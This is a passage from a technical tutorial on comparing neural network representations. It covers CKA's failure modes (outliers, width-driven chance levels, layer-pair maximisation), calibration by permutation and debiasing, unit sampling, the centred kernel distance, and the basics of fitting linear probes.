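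The transformer results are much less favourable to linear CKA. All the measures scored well above chance, but at this position only linear regression did worse than linear CKA. Linear CKA did better at the other three positions tested (79% to 96%), but plain CCA still beat it at two of them. CCA needs more inputs than units, and the 75,804 tokens provided far more. The test that made CKA popular is therefore a weak reason to prefer linear CKA to CCA for a language model's residual stream when inputs are plentiful. The test also checks only which layer scores highest, so it doesn't establish what a score of 0.6 means.

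### Shifting some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that a simple change to the activations can greatly reduce linear CKA. Take a centred representation matrix X, leave a subset S of the inputs where they are, and move all the others a distance c in the same direction v. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered version approaches

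ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR

where ρ is the share of inputs in S and PR is the participation ratio of X.

After a large shift, nearly all the variance lies along v, and the only difference between inputs that still matters is whether they moved. The formula then measures how well that distinction matches the original geometry, and the match is usually poor.

A single outlier can bring CKA close to zero. After centring, moving every input except one has the same effect as moving that one in the opposite direction. With 10,000 inputs, the first factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), is about 0.0001. If the outlier started at a typical distance from the mean, the second factor is 1, and with a participation ratio of 50, the third is 7.1. CKA therefore approaches 0.0007 as the outlier moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not changed.

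The outlier has to move a long way to lower CKA substantially. In this example, if v is a direction in which the other inputs vary little, CKA falls to about 0.71 when the outlier has moved 38 times the typical length of a centred activation, and to 0.14 at 100 times. Moving that far would be extraordinary for most inputs, but not for the first token in many current language models.

Another version of the theorem keeps the classes separable. Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes S from the other inputs by checking whether w · x exceeds a threshold. If v is at right angles to w, then

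w · (x + cv) = w · x

and the classifier gives every input exactly the same score as before, with the same margin. CKA still falls to the limit above. More generally, the next layer ignores the shift completely if all its weight vectors are at right angles to v.

Davari and colleagues tested this on artificial data and a real network. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. Linear CKA between the original and shifted points quickly fell below 0.2 (the formula gives a limit of 0.11), and so did Gaussian CKA with wider bandwidths. With σ at 0.2 times the median, Gaussian CKA did not change, probably because the kernel matrix was close to the identity before and after the shift. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they moved the last-layer activations of one class without crossing the boundaries between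 classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier was still over 90% accurate on both versions.

### Training a network to change its score

Davari and colleagues then trained networks to have particular CKA scores between their layers while keeping their outputs close to the original ones. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%:

| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
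| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

They could make the table of scores look like a carrot or a Christmas tree, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. On images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, average accuracy was 66.0% for the original and 65.5% to 66.0% for the three networks in the table, so the networks also behaved similarly outside the ordinary test images. In some settings, low scores came with a larger drop in accuracy. A vision transformer fell from 88.7% to 85.2%, and one Gaussian version of the experiment reached only 81.7%.

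In the network with high scores between all layers, part of one class had moved far away from everything else. Training had produced the subset shift on its own.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar result in language models. Training the models to have low CKA with one another lowered the CKA between their representations, but the gradients of the next-word task still had high CKA, and the models' predictions hardly differed. In image classifiers, the same objective also lowered the similarity of the gradients.

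A low CKA doesn't establish that two networks behave differently, because the experiments show that CKA can be low even when behaviour doesn't differ. These networks were built to produce misleading CKA values, so the problem may be less common in practice, and Davari and colleagues accept that many applications may never involve such shifts. The risk is greatest when someone has trained a model against CKA, or when nobody knows how a model was trained.

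### A few dominant inputs

Outliers can also raise CKA, and there is good evidence of this from ordinary training. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) computed CKA between all pairs of layers in image classifiers of different sizes. In networks that were large relative to their training set, they found long runs of consecutive layers with very high similarity, which they called blocks. One principal component accounted for most of the variance in these layers and passed almost unchanged from each layer to the next. Removing it nearly eliminated the blocks.

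*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), by the same researchers, traces that component to a few images whose values on it were orders of magnitude above the median. Most images had small values. In one network the few images had blue backgrounds, and in another with the same architecture but a different random seed, they had white backgrounds. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did.

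Leaving the 10% most dominant images out of the comparison removed the blocks in all three training runs examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough. Gaussian and cosine kernels also produced blocks, but weaker ones than the linear kernel.

Nguyen and colleagues found that they could delete some of the layers inside a block with little loss of accuracy, so these layers did add little, as the high scores suggested. But the scores reflected how the layers treated a small group of images, and would have been different on a dataset without those images.

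A similar problem should affect token-level comparisons of language models. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens are first tokens, and their representations are 300 times as long as a typical token's and all point the same way within a model. Two models with this pattern have a CKA of almost exactly 1, even if their representations of the other 9,900 tokens have nothing in common. If only one of the models has the pattern, CKA is close to 0. The image classifiers had different dominant inputs in different seeds, so their blocks did not match across networks. First tokens are the same in every model that receives the same text, which makes the false agreement harder to notice. Excluding first tokens from the comparison removes the false agreement.

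### Comparing across datasets and across several networks

CKA scores also depend on which ordinary inputs are used. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) computed linear CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the scores on one dataset explain a little over half of the variation in the scores on another. Scores varied the most for pairs of models with moderate similarity.

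The training objective mattered more than the model's architecture or size. Relative similarities carried over best from one dataset to another between self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and worst between models trained on class labels and models trained on images with captions. Similarities measured on medical images and photographs of aircraft agreed poorly with those measured on most other datasets.

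The relation between CKA and performance also depended on the dataset. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet, which covers a thousand varied classes, many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. A low score between two models on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that one is worse.

Language models show the same dependence. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 276 pairs of models on encyclopedia text, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions about truthfulness. Scores on the encyclopedia text agreed relatively poorly with scores on one of the mathematics sets. On the encyclopedia text, CKA ranged from 0.106 to 0.92, and the lowest score was for the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. It seems unlikely that these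 two models have less in common than any other pair. A few very large activations in one of them would be enough to produce such a score, so it would be worth looking for these first.

One remedy is to avoid interpreting absolute values. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) reports only how CKA on one fixed dataset changes as a model loses and recovers abilities. Another remedy is to repeat the comparison on several datasets and report the range.

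1 − CKA is also not a proper distance, which matters when comparing more than two networks, because it can violate the triangle inequality. If three one-unit layers P, Q and R have correlations of 0.866 between P and Q, 0.866 between Q and R, and 0.5 between P and R, squaring these gives CKA scores of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The distance from P to R is then 0.75, but the distances from P to Q and from Q to R add up to only 0.5. Davari and colleagues credit this observation to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021). The violation can mislead clustering and nearest-neighbour methods that assume a proper distance. Taking the arccosine of CKA fixes this by giving the angle between the two centred Gram matrices. In the example, the angles from P to Q and from Q to R are 41 degrees each, which add up to more than the 76 degrees from P to R.

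### What a high or low score supports

A high score means that the directions of greatest variance arrange these inputs in nearly the same way in both layers. It also means that heavily regularised linear probes on the two layers make similar predictions on average. Suppose we give each input a random label, train a linear regression on each layer with a very heavy penalty on large weights, and compare the predictions. The predictions from X are proportional to Kz, where z is the vector of labels, and those from Y are proportional to Lz. Over many random labellings, the average inner product of Kz and Lz is tr(KL), the total in step 3. CKA is this average after normalisation. Because it averages over all possible labels, we can infer little from it about any particular property, especially one that depends on small components.

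Two networks can have a high CKA score without having learned the same thing, or anything at all. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained image classifier with one trained on random labels and one not trained at all. The early layers had fairly high CKA, although their filters looked completely different and they were not equally useful when tested with probes. This is probably because early layers, even random ones, preserve much of the geometry of the images. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the size of this effect varies. An untrained network of the same architecture is therefore a useful comparison.

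A high CKA score also does not establish that two models behave similarly. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, argues that models can agree in their representations but reason differently. It adds that the agreement may come from shared failures.

A high CKA score is most useful as a reason to run another test. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to find that more than half of the layers in one very deep network were very similar to the last. This only suggested that the later layers added nothing useful for the task. They confirmed it by training probes on each layer and finding that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

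A low score means that the largest-variance structure differs on these inputs, but the next layer may be able to undo the difference. In the running example, stretching unit 1 tenfold lowers CKA with the original to 0.49, although each version is an exact linear function of the other. Replacing unit 1 with 100 identical copies has the same effect, because it produces the same Gram matrix.

Noise can lower the score too. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except for irrelevant noise in one of them. When the noise is strong and spread over many more dimensions than there are inputs, CKA is at most about √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the shared signal and n is the number of inputs. For a ten-dimensional signal and 1,000 inputs, this bound is 0.10.

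Two quick checks help explain a low score. Recomputing CKA without the 1% of inputs that have the longest centred activations shows whether outliers are responsible. The second check uses linear regression to predict each layer from the other and measures the error on new inputs. If both predictions are accurate, the layers contain the same information up to a linear map, and the low CKA comes from differences in scale.

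## Chance levels and sampling error

In the running example, the two-unit layer and the one-unit layer have a CKA of 0.86, but with only three inputs this is only weak evidence that they agree. The one-unit layer outputs 4 for input A and 1 for the others. CKA would be 0.69 if the 4 were for input C instead, and 0.17 if it were for B. The average over these three pairings of outputs with inputs is 0.57, and a random pairing produces 0.86 one time in three.

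There is a formula for this average. Shuffling one layer's inputs changes neither layer's participation ratio (PR), and the mean CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly

√(PR_X × PR_Y) / (n − 1)

where both participation ratios come from the n inputs at hand. In the example they are 1.32 and 1, which gives 1.15 / 2 = 0.57. Chance CKA is therefore high when the activations spread over many dimensions relative to the number of inputs.

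### Why wide layers look alike

Suppose X and Y are unrelated representation matrices with n inputs and d units each, filled with independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1.

1. The numerator of linear CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², sums d² squared inner products between unrelated centred columns. Each has an expected value of n − 1, so the total is d²(n − 1).
2. In the denominator, ‖XᵀX‖² has d diagonal terms, with an expected value of (n − 1)(n + 1) each, and d(d − 1) other terms of n − 1. These add up to d(n − 1)(n + d), and ‖YᵀY‖² has the same expected value.
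3. CKA is therefore about d²(n − 1) / (d(n − 1)(n + d)) = d/(n + d).

The numerator is a sum of d² squared inner products. Each is small, but none is negative, so they add up. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 units, unrelated layers score 4,096 / (1,024 + 4,096) = 0.80. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calls this the width confounder, because a wider model appears more similar to everything.

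For layers of different widths, the chance level is √(d_X d_Y / ((n + d_X)(n + d_Y))). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives almost the same formula and compares a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with others of 10 to 250,000 units. Over that range, the first formula rises from 0.07 to 0.71.

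For Gaussian data with unequal variances, the same steps give PR/(n + PR), where PR is the participation ratio of the true covariance. A 4,096-unit layer with a participation ratio of 50 has a chance level of 0.05 at 1,024 inputs, so the 0.80 is close to a worst case. Width still matters in practice. When Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of trained vision models on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to beat chance correlated at 0.88 with the models' combined width.

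Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. For each input, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each representation, calculates the share that appear in both lists, and averages this share over inputs. If the representations are unrelated, each of the n − 1 other inputs is equally likely to be a neighbour, so a neighbour in one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being in the other. This probability does not depend on the number of units, and the researcher chooses k.

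| Inputs | CKA, participation ratio 50 | CKA, 768 equal directions | CKA, 4,096 equal directions | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Width also inflates CKA between layers that share a signal. Gröger and colleagues consider two layers that mix a common Gaussian signal with independent noise. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever its true value c. With n inputs and d units per layer, measured CKA is about (cn + d)/(n + d). For a true CKA of 0.25, 1,024 inputs and 4,096 units, this gives 0.85, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.80 of unrelated layers without knowing the chance level.

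### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compute the similarity of every pair and report the highest. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, and the highest of 1,024 scores is above a typical one even if all of them are noise. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 scores, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. Gröger and colleagues prove that this maximum grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, even when the scores are correlated. Deeper models, which also tend to be wider, therefore get higher maximum scores by chance.

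Picking the highest-scoring of many layer pairs raises CKA by an amount that depends on the number of inputs. For unrelated Gaussian layers, CKA has a standard deviation of roughly √2/(n + PR) over random pairings, where n is the number of inputs and PR is the participation ratio. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 directions of equal variance, the standard deviation is 0.0003, so picking the best of 1,000 pairs adds only about 0.001 to the mean of 0.80. With 100 inputs and a participation ratio of 5, the mean is 0.048 and the standard deviation is 0.013, so picking the best of 1,000 pairs roughly doubles the score.

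The layers of real networks differ in participation ratio, and so in chance level. Taking the maximum over layers therefore tends to select those with the highest chance level, which may not be the ones that match best.

### Calibration by permutation

Gröger and colleagues correct both inflations by breaking the pairing between the two models' inputs and repeating the entire analysis. Any similarity that remains is due to chance.

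1. Compute the statistic to be reported, T. This may be the CKA of one pair of layers or the maximum over all pairs.
2. Put the rows of the second model's representation matrices in a random order, using the same order for every layer.
3. Recompute the whole statistic, including the search for the best pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort the shuffled values together with T and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
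6. Compute the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as T) / (1 + the number of shuffles).
7. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

Using the same order for every layer preserves the correlations between layers, which affect how far the maximum rises by chance. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum does not correct for this rise. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models with 2 to 128 unrelated layers each, the maximum still rose with depth under that method, but stayed flat when they calibrated the maximum itself.

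Step 7 rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. In the Gaussian example, the measured 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which is the true value. Subtracting the threshold without dividing would give 0.05.

The procedure takes little compute for CKA and neighbour overlap, because a shuffle only relabels a Gram matrix or a list of neighbours. Gröger and colleagues ran 200 shuffles for CKA in 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old consumer graphics card. CCA and Procrustes distance take longer because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

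The p-value is valid only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every pairing would be equally likely if there were no real relationship. Grouped inputs violate this. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 tokens from 100 documents, with each model giving tokens from the same document similar activations. The number of independent inputs is then closer to 100 than 10,000, and shuffling individual tokens makes the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that keep the groups intact. These can exchange whole documents, which is simplest if they have equal length, or shuffle tokens only within each document, which tests whether the models agree on anything beyond which document a token came from.

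The procedure also does not protect against the false agreement that first tokens can cause. Shuffling moves these tokens to different rows in the two models, and CKA drops sharply, so the original score looks highly significant.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Part of their evidence was that better language models have representations more similar to those of vision models, even though the language models are trained only on text and the vision models only on images.

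Gröger and colleagues repeated this analysis on the same kind of data, 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They compared language models from three families with vision models from five, 204 pairs in all, and took the maximum over layers for each pair. The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance levels could differ greatly between models. For each measure, they then correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability:

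| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Much of the apparent convergence in CKA was therefore an artefact of model size, while the trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed. Gaussian CKA with a narrow kernel, which depends on the distances between close inputs, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that representations in different models are becoming more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and found the same pattern between language models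 and video models.

The remaining 0.45 for linear CKA is a moderate correlation, so the paper's claim that the global trend "largely disappears" is a little strong. The result also concerns only the trend, not whether the models share anything at all. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both kinds of measure, most with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles can give.

Neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the dataset. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* cites work by Koepke and colleagues (2026), who found that measured alignment drops markedly as the sample grows, and that the upward trend is absent in newer models. With more inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are closer together, so two representations must match in finer detail to share them. A low chance level therefore doesn't make neighbour overlaps from datasets of different sizes comparable.

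### Leaving out self-pairs

Nearly all of CKA's chance score comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry pairs an input with itself and equals the squared length of its centred activation vector, which is positive in both layers whatever they represent. For unrelated Gaussian layers and n inputs, the diagonals contribute all but a fraction 1/n of the expected numerator. Leaving out the diagonals is therefore an alternative to shuffling.

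The usual correction is an unbiased estimator of HSIC by Song and colleagues. Set the diagonals of K and L to zero, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of row i in each. The estimator is

[Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ kᵢ)(Σ lᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term compares pairs of different inputs, and the other two do the centring. The formula needs at least four inputs. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in place of HSIC in both the numerator and the denominator. For unrelated layers, debiased CKA scatters around zero, so slightly negative values are normal.

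Murphy and colleagues show how much the correction can change a conclusion. They compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures (720 in the fMRI data). Ordinary CKA was nearly as high after they shuffled the pictures as before, and it was also high when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. Debiased CKA was zero in both controls. On the correctly paired fMRI data it was small but positive, and it matched early visual areas with early network layers and later areas with later layers, as previous studies had found. It showed no agreement on the MEG recordings.

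Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly reflects a general structure that all brain recordings share. A simpler explanation is that shuffling the pictures leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so the chance level stays the same.

Debiased and permutation-calibrated CKA agree closely in simulations by Gröger and colleagues. Debiasing is faster and is sufficient for comparing one pair of layers. It does not correct for choosing the highest-scoring pair, which may be why debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 with capability before calibration. RSA with rank correlations does not need debiasing, because it compares only pairs of different inputs and its chance level is close to zero.

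### When the units are a sample

So far we have assumed that the inputs are a sample and the units are fixed. Neuroscientists also sample units, because they can record only some of the neurons in a brain region, and so does anyone who stores 500 of a layer's 4,096 units to save memory. The resulting error has the opposite sign to the error from sampling inputs. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that measuring too few neurons lowers CKA, because the main directions in the sample differ from those of the full population. They can partly correct this by assuming that the eigenvalues follow a power law, but only for the largest components.

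Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, give the approximate size of the effect for Gaussian units. On a fixed set of inputs, sampling N_X and N_Y units divides CKA by

√((1 + PR_X/N_X)(1 + PR_Y/N_Y))

where the participation ratios are those of the full populations. If both are 50, sampling 50 units from each side halves the score, and sampling 500 lowers it by 9%.

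The 0.80 from unrelated Gaussian layers can therefore be too high or too low, depending on what is treated as a sample. If the 4,096 units are the whole population and the 1,024 inputs are a sample, the true CKA is 0. If the inputs are fixed and the units are a sample from an infinite population, the true CKA is 1, because with infinitely many noisy units every input would be equally far from every other in both layers. For a language model whose units are all available, it is usually right to treat the inputs as the sample.

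Chun and colleagues (2025) correct for the sampling of units by also leaving out pairs in which a unit is paired with itself. These pairs occur only in the denominator of CKA, where each layer is compared with itself. The correction can fail when the units are independent of one another, because leaving out these pairs then removes most of the denominator. In Gröger and colleagues' tests with independent units, the corrected score fluctuated widely for unrelated layers and stayed near its maximum for related ones.

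### A distance that can be estimated without bias

Debiased CKA is still slightly biased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally not unbiased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in every case when the units are a sample. Their proof uses a simple example:

1. All units in system X respond to the input in the same way, f. Each unit in system Y responds like f with probability p, and otherwise in a second way that is uncorrelated with f and equally strong.
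2. The true CKA between the systems is p / √(2p² − 2p + 1).
3. A researcher who samples N units from Y can learn about p only from how many of them respond like f. That number follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in p of degree at most N.
4. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no estimator can match it over a range of values of p.

The same argument rules out an unbiased estimator of squared Procrustes distance, which in this example is 2 − 2√p.

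The centred kernel distance (CKD) avoids the problem because it does not divide by the size of the Gram matrices. It is the distance between the two centred kernels, and its square is

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y)

with each Gram matrix divided by its number of units. In the example it equals 2(1 − p)², which is a polynomial. Its unbiased estimator leaves out self-pairs of inputs in all three terms and self-pairs of units in the first two. The third term has no self-pairs of units, since its units come from different systems.

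Xiong and colleagues also bound the estimator's error. Its variance is at most a constant times (CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/n + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y, so it falls faster when the two representations are similar. This rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space, so comparing two networks on photographs doesn't require vastly more inputs than comparing them on simple patterns, although estimating a single unit's response over all photographs would. In random networks, trained image classifiers and recordings from monkeys, the variance followed the predicted pattern, while that of CKA changed irregularly across settings.

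In this bound, ε is 0.003 for an experiment that samples 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units. Increasing the inputs to 10,000 lowers ε only to 0.0021, because the number of units then limits the accuracy, so Xiong and colleagues recommend sampling similar numbers of both. If the researcher has every unit and wants to describe only that network, the units are not a sample, and only self-pairs of inputs need to be left out.

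CKD changes under uniform rescaling, so doubling all of a network's activations gives a nonzero distance between the original and doubled activations. When models' activations differ in size, the distance between them may mostly reflect that difference. CKD does not replace CKA, and Xiong and colleagues do not present it as a better measure.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

A similarity score above that of a random pairing is weak evidence that two networks have learned similar representations, because even untrained networks preserve some of the similarity between their inputs. Shuffling the pairing destroys the agreement this produces, so a permutation test can give a significant result even for untrained networks.

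Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared networks at the first layer of an image classifier. Two networks with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and its fine-tuned version had a CKA of 0.95. The comparison used just 20 images, so sampling may have raised both scores, but it would not explain why the random pair scored higher.

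To correct for this, they remove whatever the similarity of the raw inputs can predict. Let K⁰ be the Gram matrix of the inputs, such as pixel values. For each network's Gram matrix K, they fit the number α that makes K − αK⁰ as small as possible and keep the remainder. They then remove negative eigenvalues from the two remainders and compute CKA between them. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, which restores the expected order.

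In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 classifiers trained on small photographs with one trained on ImageNet, and counted how many comparisons scored above the range for randomised networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 did with the corrected measure, but with ordinary CKA either none or 28% did, depending on how they had randomised the weights. From the fifth block on, almost none did with either measure. The correction helps mainly in early layers, where representations still resemble the inputs.

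This seems to conflict with a result from Gröger and colleagues, who found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when they passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks. But their inputs were Gaussian noise, which lacks the groups of similar items found in photographs, so the test is weak evidence about natural data.

Cui and colleagues' correction assumes that input similarity has a linear effect, and adding higher powers changed little in the one network they checked. Text has no obvious counterpart to pixel values, but one could use token embeddings or the representation from an untrained network of the same architecture. The corrected score also measures something different from the ordinary one, because the correction discards input structure that both networks may have kept because it is useful. It is therefore best to report both scores.

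### Noisy inputs

The inputs can also make CKA too low. A caption describes only part of a picture, so a comparison between a vision model and a language model depends on which caption is used. This variation resembles the noise in mean-difference vectors and can again be corrected using repeated measurements.

*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* treats a model's response to one caption as the average response to all captions of that scene plus a deviation. If the deviations in the two models are unrelated, then

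observed CKA = corrected CKA × A_X × A_Y

where each reliability factor A lies between 0 and 1. For an average over r captions, A = ‖B‖ / ‖B + W/r‖, where B is the covariance of the average responses across scenes and W is the covariance of the deviations. Two captions per scene are enough to estimate both.

The correction changed the ranking of the models. Before correction, the small sentence encoder MiniLM's CKA with a vision model on 5,000 video clips was at least 0.097 higher than that of any of three language models with about 7 billion parameters. But MiniLM's representations are more consistent across different captions of the same clip, with a reliability factor of 0.58 against 0.35 for Pythia-6.9B. After correction, MiniLM scored 0.516, below Pythia-6.9B at 0.546 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.524.

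The video data provide good evidence for the method. A prediction from two captions per clip matched the CKA measured with averages of 6, 12 and 18 other captions to within 0.004 on average. On a set of photographs, the average error was 0.009 to 0.014, but the uncertainty was too large for the method to pass a test fixed in advance. The corrected score measures agreement with the average caption, so it still doesn't account for anything that captions routinely leave out.

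Comparing two language models on the same caption raises the opposite problem, because their inputs share wording as well as meaning. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* therefore gives the two models different captions of the same scene. The same approach would work for testing whether two models represent the meaning of prompts similarly, if paraphrases are available.

### What to report

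A reported CKA score should come with the number of inputs n, the number of units d and the estimator, because ordinary and debiased CKA can differ by 0.8 on the same data. The participation ratio is also useful because it largely determines the chance level. If the inputs come in groups, such as tokens from the same document, the number of groups matters more than n.

The chance level should come from shuffling the actual data and repeating the search over layers used for the reported result. Reporting the threshold and the raw score alongside the calibrated score lets readers redo the calculation. Comparisons between models of different sizes need a separate threshold for each pair of models.

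Intervals are usually computed with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws n inputs with replacement and recomputes the score. A draw contains some inputs twice, and the two copies form a self-pair off the diagonal, where CKA's debiasing doesn't remove it. In tests for *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, this biased HSIC upward by as much as 180%. Weighting each input by how often it was drawn, and setting the similarity between its copies to zero, reduced the bias to below 2%. When units are also a sample, Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling inputs and units together. They warn that the bootstrap is unreliable for CKD when two representations are almost identical.

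An adequate report might read: "Debiased linear CKA was 0.31 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.34), the highest of 1,024 layer pairs, using 5,000 prompts with one token each and 4,096 units. The threshold from 500 shuffles was 0.02."

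## Linear probes, and whether the model uses what they read

CKA averages over every way of labelling the inputs, so two layers can have a high score and still differ in the one property a researcher cares about. A linear probe tests that property alone. For a property with several classes, it computes

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

from an activation vector h. The weights W and offsets b come from training on labelled examples, and the softmax turns one score per class into probabilities.

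### Fitting the probe

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models on tasks with an exactly known hidden state, such as whether a string of bits has had an odd or even number of ones so far (its parity). The following procedure is based largely on Jiang's:

1. Label the inputs and note what share of them belong to the largest class.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, and make sure that the software returns the same quantity for every model. Some libraries return the last layer's activations after the final normalisation but all other layers' before it.
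3. Split the examples by group, so that all tokens from one document or all prompts from one template end up on the same side. With a random split of tokens, a probe can succeed by recognising the document.
4. Standardise each unit, using the mean and standard deviation of the training part only.
5. Fit the probe with a penalty on large weights. Choose the strength of the penalty, and the layer if there is a choice, on a separate validation part.
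6. Measure accuracy once on the held-out part.

The penalty alone can determine which of two models scores higher. In one layer that Jiang probed, a very strong penalty lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418, so both models should get the same search over penalties. Unbalanced classes can also make accuracy misleading. When Jiang probed models for the number of open brackets in Python code, overall accuracy and the average accuracy per class differed by up to 0.55, because a few classes covered nearly all the tokens.

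Accuracy on the training examples means nothing when there are fewer examples than units. In the running example, a straight line can separate inputs A, B and C according to any of their 8 possible labellings, because the three points do not lie on one line. With a fourth point it can do so for at most 14 of the 16 labellings. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the general number for n points in d dimensions:

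2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The theorem assumes that the points have no special alignment. The formula gives all 2ⁿ labellings up to n = d + 1 and exactly half of them at n = 2(d + 1). In a layer of 4,096 units, a probe can therefore fit any labelling of 4,097 examples perfectly. It can also fit about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 examples, but only about 1% of those of 8,400. Perfect training accuracy on 5,000 prompts is thus what a probe would achieve if the labels came from coin flips.

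Held-out accuracy avoids this problem but has sampling error. With 200 balanced test examples, the accuracy of a probe at chance level has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, or more if the examples come in groups.

### The probe's direction is not the mean difference

A probe for two classes has one weight vector, and researchers often treat it as the direction in which the model represents the property. It generally differs from the mean-difference vector. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed activations in two independent units. Unit 1 has variance 100 in each class, unit 2 has variance 1, and the class means differ by δ = (1, 1). The most accurate linear classifier has weights

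Σ⁻¹δ = (1/100, 1/1) = (0.01, 1)

where Σ is the covariance within each class. A logistic regression with plenty of data and a weak penalty finds nearly the same direction. Its cosine with the mean difference is 1.01 / (1.00005 × 1.414) ≈ 0.71. The probe nearly ignores unit 1 because its noise hides the difference between the classes, and it classifies 69% of inputs correctly. Projecting the activations onto the mean difference instead gives only 54%.

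A probe can give a large weight to a unit that contains no information about the property. If unit 1 is the signal plus some noise and unit 2 is the same noise alone, the probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 and recovers the signal exactly. Its weights are proportional to (1, −1), while the mean difference is (1, 0). A low cosine between a probe's weights and a steering vector is therefore no evidence that they concern different properties. A very heavy penalty on unstandardised activations pulls the weights towards the mean difference.

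### Control tasks and selectivity

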